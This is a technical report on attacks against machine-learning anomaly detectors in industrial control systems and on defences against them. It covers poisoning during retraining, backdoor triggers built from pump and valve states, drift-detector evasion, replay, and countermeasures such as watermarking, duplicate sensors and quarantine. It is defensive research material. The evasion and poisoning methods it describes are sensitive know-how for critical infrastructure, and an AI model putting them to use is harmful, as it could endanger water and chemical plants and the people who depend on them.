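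## Retraining on new data without learning an attack as normal

False readings whose error grows slowly can evade a detector. If the operator then retrains the detector on recent data, the detector learns to treat those readings as normal, and a larger error later looks normal too.

Few plants can avoid retraining, because drift can make a detector flag almost everything, as Zizzo and colleagues found on SWaT. CISA and security agencies from six other countries list model drift among the known risks of AI in plants and advise owners to keep refining their models with new data (*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, 2025).

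The usual safeguard is to retrain only on data that raised no alarm, but this can exclude legitimate changes and admit attacks. If a tank's level sensor reads 5 centimetres too high after recalibration and the alarm threshold is 3 centimetres, none of its readings enters the training set and the detector never adapts. An attacker who increases the same sensor's reading by 1 centimetre between one retraining and the next triggers no alarm, so all of the falsified data enters the training set.

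### How small shifts add up

In an idealised case, a signal runs from 0 to 1, and each retraining shifts what the detector treats as normal by 0.1. The operator could compare each new model with the previous one, allowing a shift of up to 0.1 without an alarm, or with a fixed reference model, allowing a total shift of up to 0.25.

| Retraining | Shift since the previous model | Shift since the fixed reference | Previous-model check | Fixed-reference check |
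|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | pass | pass |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | pass | pass |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | pass | fail |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | pass | fail |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | pass | fail |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | pass | fail |

Each retrained model passes the check against the previous model, although the total shift reaches 0.6. In the invented utility's north reservoir, where the level runs from 0 to 5 metres, that is 3 metres, the difference between a full reservoir and the 2 metres at which the hospital loses pressure. With monthly retraining, the attacker would need half a year. The check against the fixed reference stops the process at the third retraining, when the installed model has shifted by 0.2, or 1 metre.

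Real models usually move less than this, because operators tend to mix new data with old, so an attacker would need more rounds. Going slower still doesn't defeat the fixed reference, because even at 0.01 per retraining, the total passes 0.25 at the 26th retraining. However, real drift of more than 0.25 also fails the check, and someone then has to decide whether the change is genuine.

According to NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), gradual change probably means drift, while abrupt change probably means that someone is tampering with the model. This advice is sensible against an attacker who moves quickly, but an operator who relied on it would approve all six rounds in the table.

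### Poisoning a detector that keeps learning

Kravchik and colleagues tested this kind of poisoning on neural detectors. Their attacker wants the detector to accept a particular later attack, such as reporting a low level in a full tank so that it overflows. The attacker controls a sensor that sends false readings to both the controller and the detector, knows everything about the detector's model, and knows when the operator retrains it. An attacker who didn't know the schedule would have to repeat the false data over a longer period.

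For the attack to work, the false data must stay below the threshold, because the operator retrains only on data that raised no alarm. The retrained detector must also still accept ordinary data, since a sudden run of false alarms would draw attention. An operator who checks the new model only against normal data will therefore not detect the poisoning.

For the test on SWaT, the researchers chose seven recorded attacks that falsify a tank level. The recording doesn't contain the true levels during those attacks, so they rebuilt the attacks by making the same changes to normal data. Each detector monitored only three or four related signals, and the attacker could alter one of them. They generated the false data with a simple method and with one that uses the detector's internal calculations, and stopped each search after 300 attempts.

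| Consecutive readings the detector rebuilds together | Attacks hidden, simple method | Batches of false data needed | Attacks hidden, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 7 | 1 to 11 | 6 of 7 |
| 10 | 6 of 7 | 1 to 31 | 5 of 7 |
| 20 | 6 of 7 | 4 to 35 | 5 of 7 |
| 30 | 6 of 7 | 5 to 39 | 4 of 7 |

These detectors were fairly tolerant. For four of the seven attacks, the threshold was 0.2 on a signal with a range of 1, equivalent to a metre in the north reservoir. The other three had a threshold of 0.1, partly because the two most gradual attacks needed only one or two batches at 0.2. Kravchik and colleagues found that the threshold could go as low as 0.05 on SWaT without causing false alarms, so a utility that had set its threshold carefully would have been harder to poison than the table suggests.

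On artificial signals, both methods could make the detector accept almost any attack given unlimited time. In many of those tests, however, the attacker needed several times as much false data as original training data. A human operator has more chances to notice a problem over such a long period, and the plant's own drift may undo the attacker's changes to the detector.

### The simulated chemical plant

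Kravchik and colleagues also tried the simple method on the Tennessee Eastman simulation, where twenty controllers react to each false reading. They ran four attacks, each meant to force a shutdown after the falsification had ended and in a different part of the plant from the falsified sensor, so that the cause would be hard to find.

| Attack | Alarms without poisoning | Alarms after poisoning | Batches of false data |
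|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 276 | 0 | 11 |
| 2 | 349 | 71 | 5 |
| 3 | 73 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 133 | 0 | 4 |

The 71 remaining alarms came immediately before the shutdown, too late for an operator to act on them.

Poisoning worked in all four cases, but it required two extra models trained on the simulator. The controllers' response to each false reading changed other signals, and those changes raised alarms unless the attacker could predict them, so one model forecast how the plant would respond. The false data could also shut the plant down too early, so the other model forecast whether it would shut down. An attacker would need an accurate simulation of the plant to build either model.

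In one of the test's attacks, the simulated plant shut down more often, and after smaller falsifications, once the poisoning had begun. Unexplained trips or near-trips are therefore a good reason to hold data from that period back from retraining.

### What happens when the attacker knows less

In all of these successes, the attacker had complete knowledge of the detector. To test attackers with less knowledge, Kravchik and colleagues prepared false data for one detector and used it on another, with artificial signals. Poisoning failed in all 70 configurations when the attacker prepared the data for an autoencoder and the defender used a convolutional network. The poison still lowered the convolutional detector's residual on the planned attack by about as much as it lowered the autoencoder's, but it did not hide the attack.

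Smaller differences protected the defender less. When only the training algorithm differed, 13 of 32 successful poisonings also worked with one alternative algorithm and 9 with another. False data prepared for a detector that rebuilds short runs of readings usually worked on one that rebuilds longer runs, but data prepared for longer runs usually failed on shorter ones. In the tests with different lengths, the researchers added all the false data at once without checking whether it would have raised alarms when it was added, which favours the attacker.

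Walita, Erba and colleagues (2023), in *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, could not reproduce the poisoning results on BATADAL. They suspect this is because the original study used rebuilt attacks instead of recorded ones. They then took the original SWaT models, poisoned each to hide one of the seven attacks, and tested it on the other six. The tested attack went undetected in 26 of the 42 combinations. Twelve of those 26 involve the two gradual attacks, whose residuals were already low before poisoning, so the detectors might have missed some of them anyway.

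Poisoning during retraining is possible, but it requires a patient attacker with detailed knowledge of both the detector and the plant. A contractor who maintains the detector would have much of that knowledge.

### Three countermeasures and their costs

Kravchik and colleagues tested three changes to the detector, one of which was lowering its threshold. The attacker then needed more false data, and in the SWaT attack the researchers plotted, poisoning stopped working below a certain threshold. Lowering the threshold too far causes extra false alarms, and a plant whose data drifts more than SWaT's did over eleven days will have less room to lower it.

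The second change, rebuilding longer runs of readings, also made attacks harder, as the SWaT table shows. It weakened detection slightly, with the average F1 across all the attacks in SWaT falling from 0.846 with single readings to between 0.824 and 0.831 with runs of 10 to 40.

The most promising change was to run two detectors side by side, one reconstructing 2 readings at a time and the other 22, and to raise an alarm if either detects an anomaly. The attacker then has to produce false data that shifts both models at once.

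| Size of the planned false reading | Batches needed, short detector alone | Long detector alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 5 | 62 |

In this test, each batch covered two full cycles of the signal, and the original training set covered twenty. If a cycle were one day, poisoning a single detector to accept the larger error would take 10 to 16 days. Poisoning the pair would take 124 days, giving the operator many more opportunities to notice the falsified readings.

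The evidence for the pair is thin, because it comes from artificial signals, two error sizes and only the simple poisoning method. For the smaller error, the pair roughly doubled the attacker's work, which is useful but would hardly stop an attack. Kravchik and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for the pair. Since either detector can raise the alarm, two detectors that each flag 1% of normal readings would together flag between 1% and 2%. Given the 70 failures, an autoencoder and a convolutional network might make a better pair than two autoencoders, but none of these studies tested that combination.

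### Attacks left in the archive

Poisoning a live detector takes a skilled attacker, but a clerical mistake can contaminate an archive. Ozbek and colleagues note that an engineer may export a month of historian data without knowing that it includes an attack, that labels may start an hour late because two clocks are out of sync, and that someone may merge a clean file with a contaminated one. An intruder with access to the historian could do the same damage on purpose.

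To measure the harm, one study trained eleven detectors on supposedly normal SWaT data contaminated at rates of 1%, 3%, 5% or 10%. The contamination was either randomly chosen attack readings, the attack readings closest to the normal average, or random noise added to some of the normal readings. The data for setting the threshold and for the final test stayed clean.

For most of the detectors, the training pool held about 277,000 normal readings, so 1% of the pool is about 46 minutes of attack data in a little over three days of operation. That amount cut the F1 score of the LSTM autoencoder, the best detector on clean data, from 0.881 to about 0.440.

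| Detector | F1, clean training data | Attack readings missed, clean training data | Largest fall in F1 in any test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detection | 0.874 | 20% | 0.674 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 |
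| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
| Histograms of each signal | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |

The other two detectors started at F1 scores of 0.754 and 0.726 and lost at most 0.182 and 0.126.

Detectors that compare a new reading with its closest neighbours in the training data had the worst losses. The nearest-neighbour detector scores a reading by its distance to the fifth closest training reading, so five stray attack readings close to a new attack can make it look familiar. An isolation forest averages a hundred random trees, each built from a sample of 256 readings. At 1% contamination, a tree would contain two or three attack readings on average, too few to change much. PCA, which describes all the readings with a small number of broad patterns, is also hard to shift with a few odd ones.

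Contaminated training data did not lower the isolation forest's score, but that score was already the second lowest, and the model missed 42% of the attack readings even after clean training. An operator who is confident that the archive contains no attacks would do better with the LSTM autoencoder. For other operators, Ozbek and colleagues consider PCA and the one-class support vector machine the best compromise in their tests, partly because both train in seconds.

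The contamination consisted of ordinary attack readings and random noise, none of it tuned to the detector, so PCA's stability here doesn't mean that it resists deliberate poisoning. As Ozbek and colleagues note, Rubinstein and colleagues showed in 2009, outside industrial control, that carefully chosen data can shift what a PCA detector treats as normal.

Some features of the test probably exaggerate the harm. The added readings came from the same 36 attacks as the test readings, and for most detectors a random split divided them, so an added reading could be one second away from a tested one. An archive that contained a different attack might do less damage. For the LSTM autoencoder, the researchers added scattered attack readings to the training data rather than leaving one whole attack in the log. The test could also understate the harm, because they set each threshold on clean, labelled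 data, which most utilities don't have. In a real plant, the mistake that left attack readings in the training data would probably leave them in the threshold data too. All the results come from one test bed.

The random noise hardly affected any detector, although the researchers tried only one noise level. They didn't test a sensor that is consistently wrong in one direction, which is a different problem.

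### Backdoors

Kravchik and colleagues had to decide in advance which attack to hide and know what its readings would look like. Walita and colleagues removed that requirement with a backdoor, a hidden reaction that an attacker trains into a model. A detector with a backdoor behaves normally until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. The detector then tends to accept the data, whatever else is happening.

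The attacker needs access twice. Before training, they must be able to change the training data, which an insider or an outside company that trains the detector for the plant could do. During the later attack, they must be able to alter some of the data that the supervisory computer sends to the detector. They don't need to know how the plant will behave.

The most effective trigger was a combination of pump and valve states that never occurs in normal operation. The altered training data pairs this combination with ordinary sensor readings, so the detector learns to treat it as normal. When the intruder reports the same combination during the attack, the detector's residual falls.

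On the 14 BATADAL attacks, the detector's average recall was 0.58 without a backdoor and 0.19 with the most successful version, which chose its trigger using techniques from earlier evasion attacks. An attacker limited to one controller's pumps and valves reduced recall only to 0.52. The 0.19 is a best case for the attacker because it averages the best result found for each attack. When the researchers retrained the detector ten times with different random choices and tested it on 1,000 attack readings, the same version left recall between 0.44 and 0.55, compared with almost 1.00 for a clean detector. The effect also varied by attack, with the detector missing two attacks completely and keeping a recall above 0.8 on two others.

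The backdoor lowered the model's performance on ordinary test data, where the trigger was absent. Accuracy fell only from 93.6% to 91.9%, so a utility that checked only accuracy would probably approve the model. Recall fell more, from 0.60 to 0.47, and an operator who still had a trusted older model could detect the drop by testing both models on recorded attacks.

The researchers discuss several defences from image recognition and conclude that detecting such backdoors remains an open problem. In this network, though, the trigger is easier to find. Twelve pumps and valves that are each on or off can form 4,096 combinations, and the researchers found that 4,008 of them never appear in the normal data, which leaves only 88 that do. An engineer can list the combinations in any new training file and ask about each one that wasn't there before, without machine learning.

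This check will also find legitimate new combinations, such as when a plant starts using a spare pump, so someone has to review them. It misses triggers made from sensor values, which were less effective in the study but still reduced recall on the 1,000-reading test from almost 1.00 to about 0.72.

### When the attacker targets the drift check

Some operators retrain when a drift detector finds a lasting change, rather than on a schedule. A drift detector compares recent data with older data and signals when they differ by more than chance would explain. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) pointed out that most such methods assume drift is unrelated to the model in use. An attacker who causes drift on purpose breaks that assumption.

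*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes two kinds of harm. During a stable period, an attacker can create a false drift that makes the model adapt when it shouldn't. During a real drift, false data can misdirect the adaptation or cancel it. The first kind makes the poisoning described above easier, because an attacker who can trigger retraining doesn't have to guess when it will happen.

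An attacker may also be able to hide a real change. In *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer studied the most common type of detector, which compares two windows of data. They proved that it misses any change that averages out to the same mixture of values in both windows of every pair it compares.

Suppose a valve normally switches between open and closed every ten minutes, so it is open for half of each day. An attacker then keeps it open for twelve hours and closed for twelve. A drift detector that compares the proportion of open and closed readings in any 24 hours with a normal day in the past would find no change, but a tank behind the valve could overflow in the meantime.

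Hiding a change this way depends on knowing the window. In tests on artificial data, Hinder and colleagues found that a detector with a fixed reference window of 100 readings missed a periodic change that one with a window of 150 clearly detected. They also showed that a combination of drift detectors can miss only the changes that every detector in it misses. An operator can therefore miss fewer changes by running several detectors with different windows. The researchers warn that their hidden changes may be numerically unstable, which could make them hard to produce in practice.

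The same blind spot can be useful. Hinder and colleagues looked for a leak in the pressure readings of a water network. A detector that compared one day with the next flagged every weekend. When it compared weeks instead, it ignored the weekly pattern and mainly flagged the leak.

Research on malware suggests that a drift detector can also hinder an attacker. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot studied attackers who had to fool a malware classifier and evade a drift detector. With one of the two drift detectors they tested, larger changes to a file could lower the attacker's overall success, because the file no longer resembled anything in the training data. Adding more poisoned training samples could have the same effect. With the other drift detector, some large changes worked better for the attacker. Software files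 are very different from process data, so this is only weak support for using a drift detector as a second check before retraining.

The valve example is a reason for a plant to compare more than the overall mix of values. A fixed reference model that estimates each reading from the readings around it would detect that the tank was filling for hours at a time, even if the valve was open for the usual total time that day.

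### A retraining procedure

An operator needs more than one check, because the attacks enter at different points. Digital signatures let the operator detect edits to the archive, but if a sensor sends a false level, the archive will store it with a valid signature. A fixed reference limits slow poisoning but gives no protection if the reference itself came from a contaminated archive. The procedure below combines the checks, and each step depends on the one before it.

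1. Quarantine the new data. Keep it apart from the training set for a fixed time, in a store that accepts additions but no edits, and attach the alarm log and maintenance records for the same period. NSA recommends a signed, append-only database for training data, a check of its certificate before every training run, and a full audit if the check fails. If an intrusion comes to light during the quarantine, the operator can discard the data before any model has learned from it.
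2. Train a candidate model away from the live plant, and compare it with a fixed reference. Run both models on the quarantined data and measure how far apart their expected values are for each signal separately. Then run both on recorded or simulated attacks, including a false reading in each direction for every sensor whose failure could cause harm. If the candidate raises the alarm later than the reference does, find out why before going further.
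3. Ask an engineer to confirm every change that exceeds the cap, and every new combination of pump and valve states. The confirmation should name a physical cause and rest on a measurement that doesn't pass through the same sensor or network. CISA suggests handling an AI system's recommendations through the plant's existing change-management process, which would give this step an owner and a record.
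4. Install the candidate, and keep everything needed to go back. That means the old model, its threshold, its training data and the dates the data covers. CISA advises owners to maintain a known good state so that they can tell when to restore from a backup, and to decide in advance when performance is poor enough to return to a system without AI.

Quarantining new data delays the detector's adjustment to changes in the plant. With a three-month quarantine, the training data for a detector running in July ends in April, so the detector may raise more false alarms in a dry summer. Including the previous summer's data helps if the plant has it. A shorter quarantine reduces the delay but leaves less time to discover an intrusion before the data is used for training.

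The reference also becomes outdated, and the procedure is most vulnerable when the operator replaces it. Each replacement gives a patient attacker another 0.25 to use. The operator should therefore replace the reference only for signals that have really changed, and only after someone has checked the critical sensors against independent instruments.

The invented utility shows how the third and fourth steps might work. It retrains every month, with a cap of 0.25 on each signal, and at the third retraining two signals exceed the cap. One is the flow in the main downstream of the north reservoir, which is 0.3 higher at night than the reference model predicts. Maintenance records show that a new housing estate joined the network in May, and the estate's billing meter, which sends its data by a separate route, shows the same increase. The engineer approves the change and updates the reference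 for that signal only.

The second signal is the reservoir's level, which the station reports as 0.3, or 1.5 metres, higher than the reference model predicts from the pumps and flows. The records show no work on the sensor. A technician measures the reservoir with a tape and finds the true level 1.5 metres below the reported one. The utility rejects the candidate and treats the difference as a possible attack, although a failing sensor would look the same at this point.

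The reference model's residuals show that the difference began about three months earlier. The two models installed since then have learned an error of up to 1 metre as normal, so the utility goes back to the last model trained entirely on data from before the difference began. That model's training data doesn't include the housing estate, so it will raise false alarms about the night flow until the utility can train a new one. In the meantime, the duty engineer relies on the float switch and a daily tape measurement.

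## Choosing defences and counting their cost

After its detector learned a false level as normal, the invented utility relied on a float switch and a tape measure, crude tools that worked because the intruder couldn't reach them. A plant should spend first on readings that an attacker can't falsify, because even an excellent model depends on the data it receives.

### Authenticated readings

A device that authenticates its messages attaches a short code computed from the message and a secret key. The receiver recomputes the code and rejects the message if the two differ. Someone on the network without the key can still read the values but can't change them. The message also needs a counter or time stamp, since otherwise an intruder could replay an old message with its valid code.

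CISA says secure versions of industrial protocols have been available for over two decades, MeriTalk reports, yet many plants still run the old ones, which let an intruder impersonate a device or change a message in transit. CISA interviewed the people who own and run these systems to find out why, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026). Industrial News' *CISA flags OT comms barriers for operators* (2026) attributes the slow adoption to cost, complexity and operational risk, all of which fall on the operator. For example, a lost key or an expired certificate makes the control room reject true readings, so an engineer may reasonably object to adding a new way for a working system to fail.

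A cheaper option is to keep the old equipment and put a gateway in front of it that authenticates the traffic between network segments. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* points out that this protects nothing beyond the gateway. An intruder between the sensor and the gateway can therefore still falsify readings.

Authentication also fails against an intruder who holds the key. In the utility's threat statement, the intruder has taken over the north station's controller. That controller would sign the false readings correctly, so the control room would accept them.

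### A second sensor on its own wire

A duplicate sensor helps when an intruder has taken over a controller, provided its reading reaches the control room by another route. Two level sensors wired to the same controller help only when one of them breaks.

Suppose the north reservoir gets a second level sensor with its own battery and mobile connection, and the control room raises an alarm when the two levels differ by more than 10 centimetres. The intruder drains the reservoir at half a metre an hour while reporting a steady level. The difference reaches 10 centimetres after 12 minutes. Even full knowledge of the learned detector wouldn't help the intruder avoid this alarm.

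The evidence for duplicate sensors is mostly calculations like this one, plus the proof that a power grid with enough protected meters can detect any false state. Controlled tests on water plants are hard to find. Each duplicate is another instrument to calibrate, and two sensors that drift apart will trigger false alarms. An intruder who reaches both routes can defeat the comparison, as can someone who physically tampers with both sensors in the tank.

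### Physical watermarking

Some signals have no practical duplicate. For these, a controller can test whether a reading is live by adding a small random signal, called a watermark, to its commands and checking whether the reading shows the plant's response. An earlier recording would not contain the response to this watermark.

Watermarking is most needed against full replay. *DynaMark* (2025), which presents a watermarking method for industrial machine tools, explains that without a watermark, the residuals during a replay have the same statistics as normal ones, so no residual test can detect the attack.

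*On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) gives the mathematics for a system whose state the sensors report directly:

r(t+1) = z(t+1) − A·z(t) − B·(u(t) + e(t))

Here z is the reported state, u is the command the controller would normally give, e is the watermark, and A and B describe the plant. In normal operation, z(t+1) includes the plant's response to e(t), so the subtraction removes it and leaves a residual uncorrelated with the watermark. In a replay, z(t+1) contains the response to an old watermark, but the formula subtracts the response to the current one, which leaves −B·e(t) in the residual. The operator multiplies the residual by the watermark at each step and averages the results. The average should be near zero in normal operation, and in a replay it drifts towards −B·Σ, where Σ is the watermark's variance.

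A larger watermark makes this easier to see but worsens control. For example, the controller of a tank might randomly add or remove a little water at each reading, while other disturbances move the residual by about 0.5 centimetres (the numbers are again invented).

| Watermark | Readings until the average is four times its usual random variation | At one reading a second | At one reading a minute |
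|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.2 cm | 100 | under 2 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| ±0.1 cm | 400 | about 7 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes |

Halving the size of the watermark quadruples the time needed to detect a replay. At one reading a minute, operators using the smaller watermark would detect the replay only after the north reservoir had drained to 2 metres.

Engineers can add a watermark to an existing plant without rebuilding it. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) adds the signal on top of the existing command, leaving the controller and detector unchanged. For linear systems, engineers can calculate precisely how much the watermark reduces control quality. Extending the methods to non-linear systems is harder, and many real processes, such as pH dosing, are non-linear.

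Recent work tries to apply the watermarking disturbance more carefully. *DynaMark* learns to vary the watermark's size with operating conditions and the detector's confidence, instead of setting it once. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) extends watermarking to controllers that steer by camera, and adds a penalty for unsafe behaviour. When the system's confidence that an attack is under way passes a threshold, it switches to a fallback controller that ignores the observations.

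An attacker who can read the commands and simulate the plant could pass the tank's watermark test by adding the expected response to a false reading. Adding a constant 20 centimetres to the true level also passes, because the falsified level still rises and falls with the watermark. Watermarking therefore helps against replayed and frozen readings but does little against a steady bias. It also needs an actuator that can make small adjustments. An on/off pump can't, and switching it at random would wear it out, which is what some attackers want.

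### Rules about physics and control logic

Written rules are the easiest effective defence to add. On SWaT, Jia and colleagues used 23 rules that Adepu and Mathur had derived from the plant's design.

These rules caught 88% of the samples that the attacker had altered to fool only the neural detector, but they stopped working once the attacker adjusted the actuator states to pass them. The table gives the neural detector's scores at each stage.

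| Situation | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tampering | 89% | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Tampering, no rules | 29% | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| Tampering, with rules in place | 86% | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Tampering adjusted to pass the rules | 40% | 0.76 | 0.14 |

Accuracy falls sharply, but recall never drops below 0.76, and most of the damage is to precision. In the last row, 86% of the readings that the detector flags are normal. These false alarms matter a good deal if a system responds to them automatically. The rows aren't perfectly comparable, because Jia and colleagues redetermined which readings counted as attacks after each alteration.

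One rule accounted for 71% of the catches, and seven of the 23 rules caught nothing. A plant that writes rules should count how often each one fires in tests, because two or three may make most of the catches. It should also write some rules for inactivity, such as "if the outlet pump has run for ten minutes, the level must have moved", to catch frozen readings like those the mined rules missed on BATADAL.

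Someone who knows the plant has to write the rules and revise them when operations change. WADI had no rule checker, so Jia and colleagues could run this part of the test only on SWaT. Many plants put such rules in the controllers, where an intruder who takes over a controller can switch them off, but keeping a copy in the control room costs little.

### Process data and network data together

An intruder who falsifies readings on the network has to send packets, which may reveal the attack even if the false readings look normal. The packet replay by Erba and colleagues that accidentally froze some values also caused a network error, which a traffic monitor might have noticed.

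They didn't test this possibility, but they released 51 weeks of simulated normal operation and 25 concealed attacks, with readings and network traffic recorded together, so that others can. The detector in their experiments used only the readings.

Their results also suggest where the combination would help least. They lowered the level in the same tank in two ways. The detector's recall was 1.00 when the attacker falsified the level reading sent between two controllers, but 0.86 when the attacker took over the controller and turned the pumps off directly. The second attack sends no false reading between controllers, so a traffic monitor would also have less to detect.

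Detectors that use network traffic and detectors that use process data miss different attacks. The substation detector that read only message headers caught blocked reports but missed changed values, while process data doesn't show who sent a value. But each added detector also raises false alarms, and a traffic monitor on a weak wireless link raises many. A plant that already records its network traffic should try using both, but one that would have to buy the recording equipment could spend the money on a second sensor first.

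### Training on altered data

Changing the model makes sense only at this stage. Adversarial training is the usual suggestion, but it fits anomaly detection awkwardly. A detector that learns only from normal data doesn't use labelled attacks, so adversarial training either turns it into a classifier or adds a classifier beside it. Even for a classifier, the gain can be small, as Li and colleagues found on the power grid.

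Jia and colleagues tried the second version, training a small neural network and a random forest to tell altered data from original data. Both scored about 99% when the test data had the same kind and size of alteration as the training data. On SWaT, classifiers trained on 10% changes to the sensors and tested on 1% changes scored 50% on an evenly split test, no better than chance. A random forest trained on 1% changes recognised the larger ones almost perfectly.

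In practice, defences should be trained on the smallest alterations that matter. Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues took roughly this approach in *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS*, using data from electric vehicle charging and from a sensor test bed that imitates a clean room. Their attacker built a substitute model and used the altered data it produced against six other models. The strongest attacks cut the recall of one tree-based detector on the charging data from 0.92 to about 0.51. A separate model trained on small alterations then detected the altered samples with an F1 of 0.93 to 0.99, including samples from attack methods it hadn't trained on. Each check took less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

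Methods that need no altered samples did badly in the same study. One family rounds or smooths the readings and raises an alarm if the detector's answer changes. Its F1 on the charging data ranged from 0.08 to 0.52. Giving the detector the rounded readings to try to remove the tampering mostly made its answers worse. An isolation forest trained on clean data had an F1 of 0.33 to 0.42.

A model that reacts to tiny changes in sensor readings may react to recalibration, which also causes tiny changes. Meskini and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test their method under drift. All four of their attacks compute changes from a model's gradients, so their results don't cover replay or frozen readings.

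### Attackers and defenders that evolve together

A fixed set of altered samples becomes outdated, so one response is to keep generating new ones. *Developing a Strong CPS Defender* (Hu, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop called Evo-Defender that does this. An attack program searches for manipulations that drive the plant into an unsafe state, favouring those unlike earlier attacks. The detector is then trained on the attacks it misses and the false alarms it raises, along with a small sample of old cases to preserve its accuracy on them.

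They ran it on the Tennessee Eastman simulation and on a real robotic arm that stacks plastic blocks. The table compares the detector, on attacks that weren't used in its training, with the best of three conventional neural detectors.

| | Attacks detected | Runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant: Evo-Defender | 89 of 103 | 7 of 103 |
| Chemical plant: best conventional detector | 103 of 103 | 36 of 103 |
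| Robotic arm: Evo-Defender | 38 of 44 | 0 of 44 |
| Robotic arm: best conventional detector | 14 of 44 | 0 of 44 |

On the chemical plant, the conventional detectors missed no attacks, but they raised false alarms so often that an operator would switch them off. Each run began with five hours of normal operation. Assuming the false alarms fell in those hours, the conventional detector raised one about every 14 hours and Evo-Defender one about every three days. In exchange, Evo-Defender missed 14 attacks, and it flagged only 36% of individual attack samples. It detects a larger share of whole attacks because one sustained stretch of alarms is enough to detect each one.

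It is less encouraging that the same program generated both the training attacks and the test attacks. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not carry over to attacks their generator wouldn't produce. The attacks are also built to sabotage the plant, with no added step to make them look normal. The method has a large hidden cost too, because the loop needs a plant that it can wreck several hundred times. A simulated chemical plant or a small robotic arm resets itself, but a town's waterworks doesn't, so the utility would first have to buy or build a good simulation.

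### Several detectors at once

An ensemble combines several detectors, and the rule for combining them matters as much as the detectors do. If three independent detectors each flag 1% of normal readings, raising an alarm when any one flags a reading gives about 3% false alarms, while requiring two of the three gives about 0.03%. But under the second rule, an attacker only has to fool two detectors. In practice the detectors also aren't independent, since a recalibrated sensor can set off all three at once.

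Ensemble defences have scored well in published tests. Meskini and colleagues describe one for industrial systems, by Babadi and colleagues, that reached 98% to 99% accuracy against two types of attack, and another for detecting electricity theft that remained effective whether or not the attacker knew the model. They also warn that such ensembles may be too slow for real-time use.

A plant should combine detectors that work in different ways. Three neural networks trained on the same normal data make a poor ensemble, because the readings Erba and colleagues crafted in a black-box attack fooled an autoencoder, an LSTM and a convolutional network. The two detectors that slowed Kravchik and colleagues' poisoning attack differed at least in how many readings they reconstructed at a time. A neural network, a CUSUM test on a physical model and a few written rules would probably differ more, and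 the last two cost almost nothing to run.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A defence looks better when tested against an attacker who doesn't know about it. Data altered to fool the old detector will often fail against a new one simply because the detector has changed, but a real intruder who fails will adjust. This problem has long been known in image recognition and similar fields. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner showed that they could get past ten published methods of detecting altered inputs.

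Jia and colleagues' rules show how large the effect is in a plant. If the experiment had stopped after the first attack, the rules would have been reported as a defence that catches 88% of altered samples.

| Defence | Study | Did the attacker adapt to it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateful test on a physical model | Urbina and colleagues | Yes, knowing the model, test and threshold | Smaller undetected deviations than with a stateless test |
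| Written rules | Jia and colleagues | Yes, seeing only pass or fail | 88% of samples caught before adapting; then the attack passed |
| Two detectors against poisoning | Kravchik and colleagues | Yes, on artificial signals | 2 to 8 times as much false data needed as for the stronger detector alone |
| Evo-Defender | Hu and colleagues | During training, not against the finished detector | 86% of unseen attacks caught |
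| Model that finds altered inputs | Meskini and colleagues | No | F1 of 0.93 to 0.99 |
| Random padding of grid readings | Riya and colleagues | No | 92% to 96% of samples caught |

The defences with the best reported results have not been tested against an informed attacker. They may still be sound, but a buyer can't directly compare the 96% in the last row with the modest result in the first, because they come from different tests.

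A utility can ask a vendor whether anyone who knew how the product worked has tried to get past it, and what happened. A vendor who replies that the method is secret is in effect saying that nobody has. For a simple test, an engineer who knows the rules and the threshold can spend a day trying to hide one recorded attack in a copy of the data.

### What happens after the alarm

Most plants send alarms to a person, which is slow, so researchers are working on software that responds by itself. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained an agent to defend an emulated plant with three supervisory computers, two controllers and two water tanks. Every 30 seconds, the agent receives six counts of network packets and uses them to estimate how far an intruder has got. It can then do nothing, or reset one computer, one tank process, or everything. A reset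 reboots the component and changes its address and passwords, which removes the intruder but may briefly interrupt the process.

Training consisted of minimising a total cost, with these prices:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Intruder has tampered with a tank | 10 per 30-second step |
| Intruder controls a supervisory computer | 1.5 per step, or 3.5 once they know how it runs the tanks |
| Reset one supervisory computer | 2 |
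| Reset one tank process | 3 |
| Reset everything | 12 |

Against three types of attacker, the best version performed nearly as well as an agent that could see the intruder's every move. One type adapts by avoiding components that the defending agent has recently reset.

Le and Stadler set the cost of resetting a tank at 3 and the cost of a tampered tank at 10 per step, so a reset is worthwhile within a single step if the chance of tampering exceeds 30%. If the tampering would otherwise continue for ten steps, or five minutes, the threshold falls to 3%. These costs are sensible for two emulated tanks but would be reckless for a pump that keeps up the pressure at a hospital, because, as Pogorelec (2026) writes in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, "the plant absorbs the outage." Le and Stadler leave operational safety to future work.

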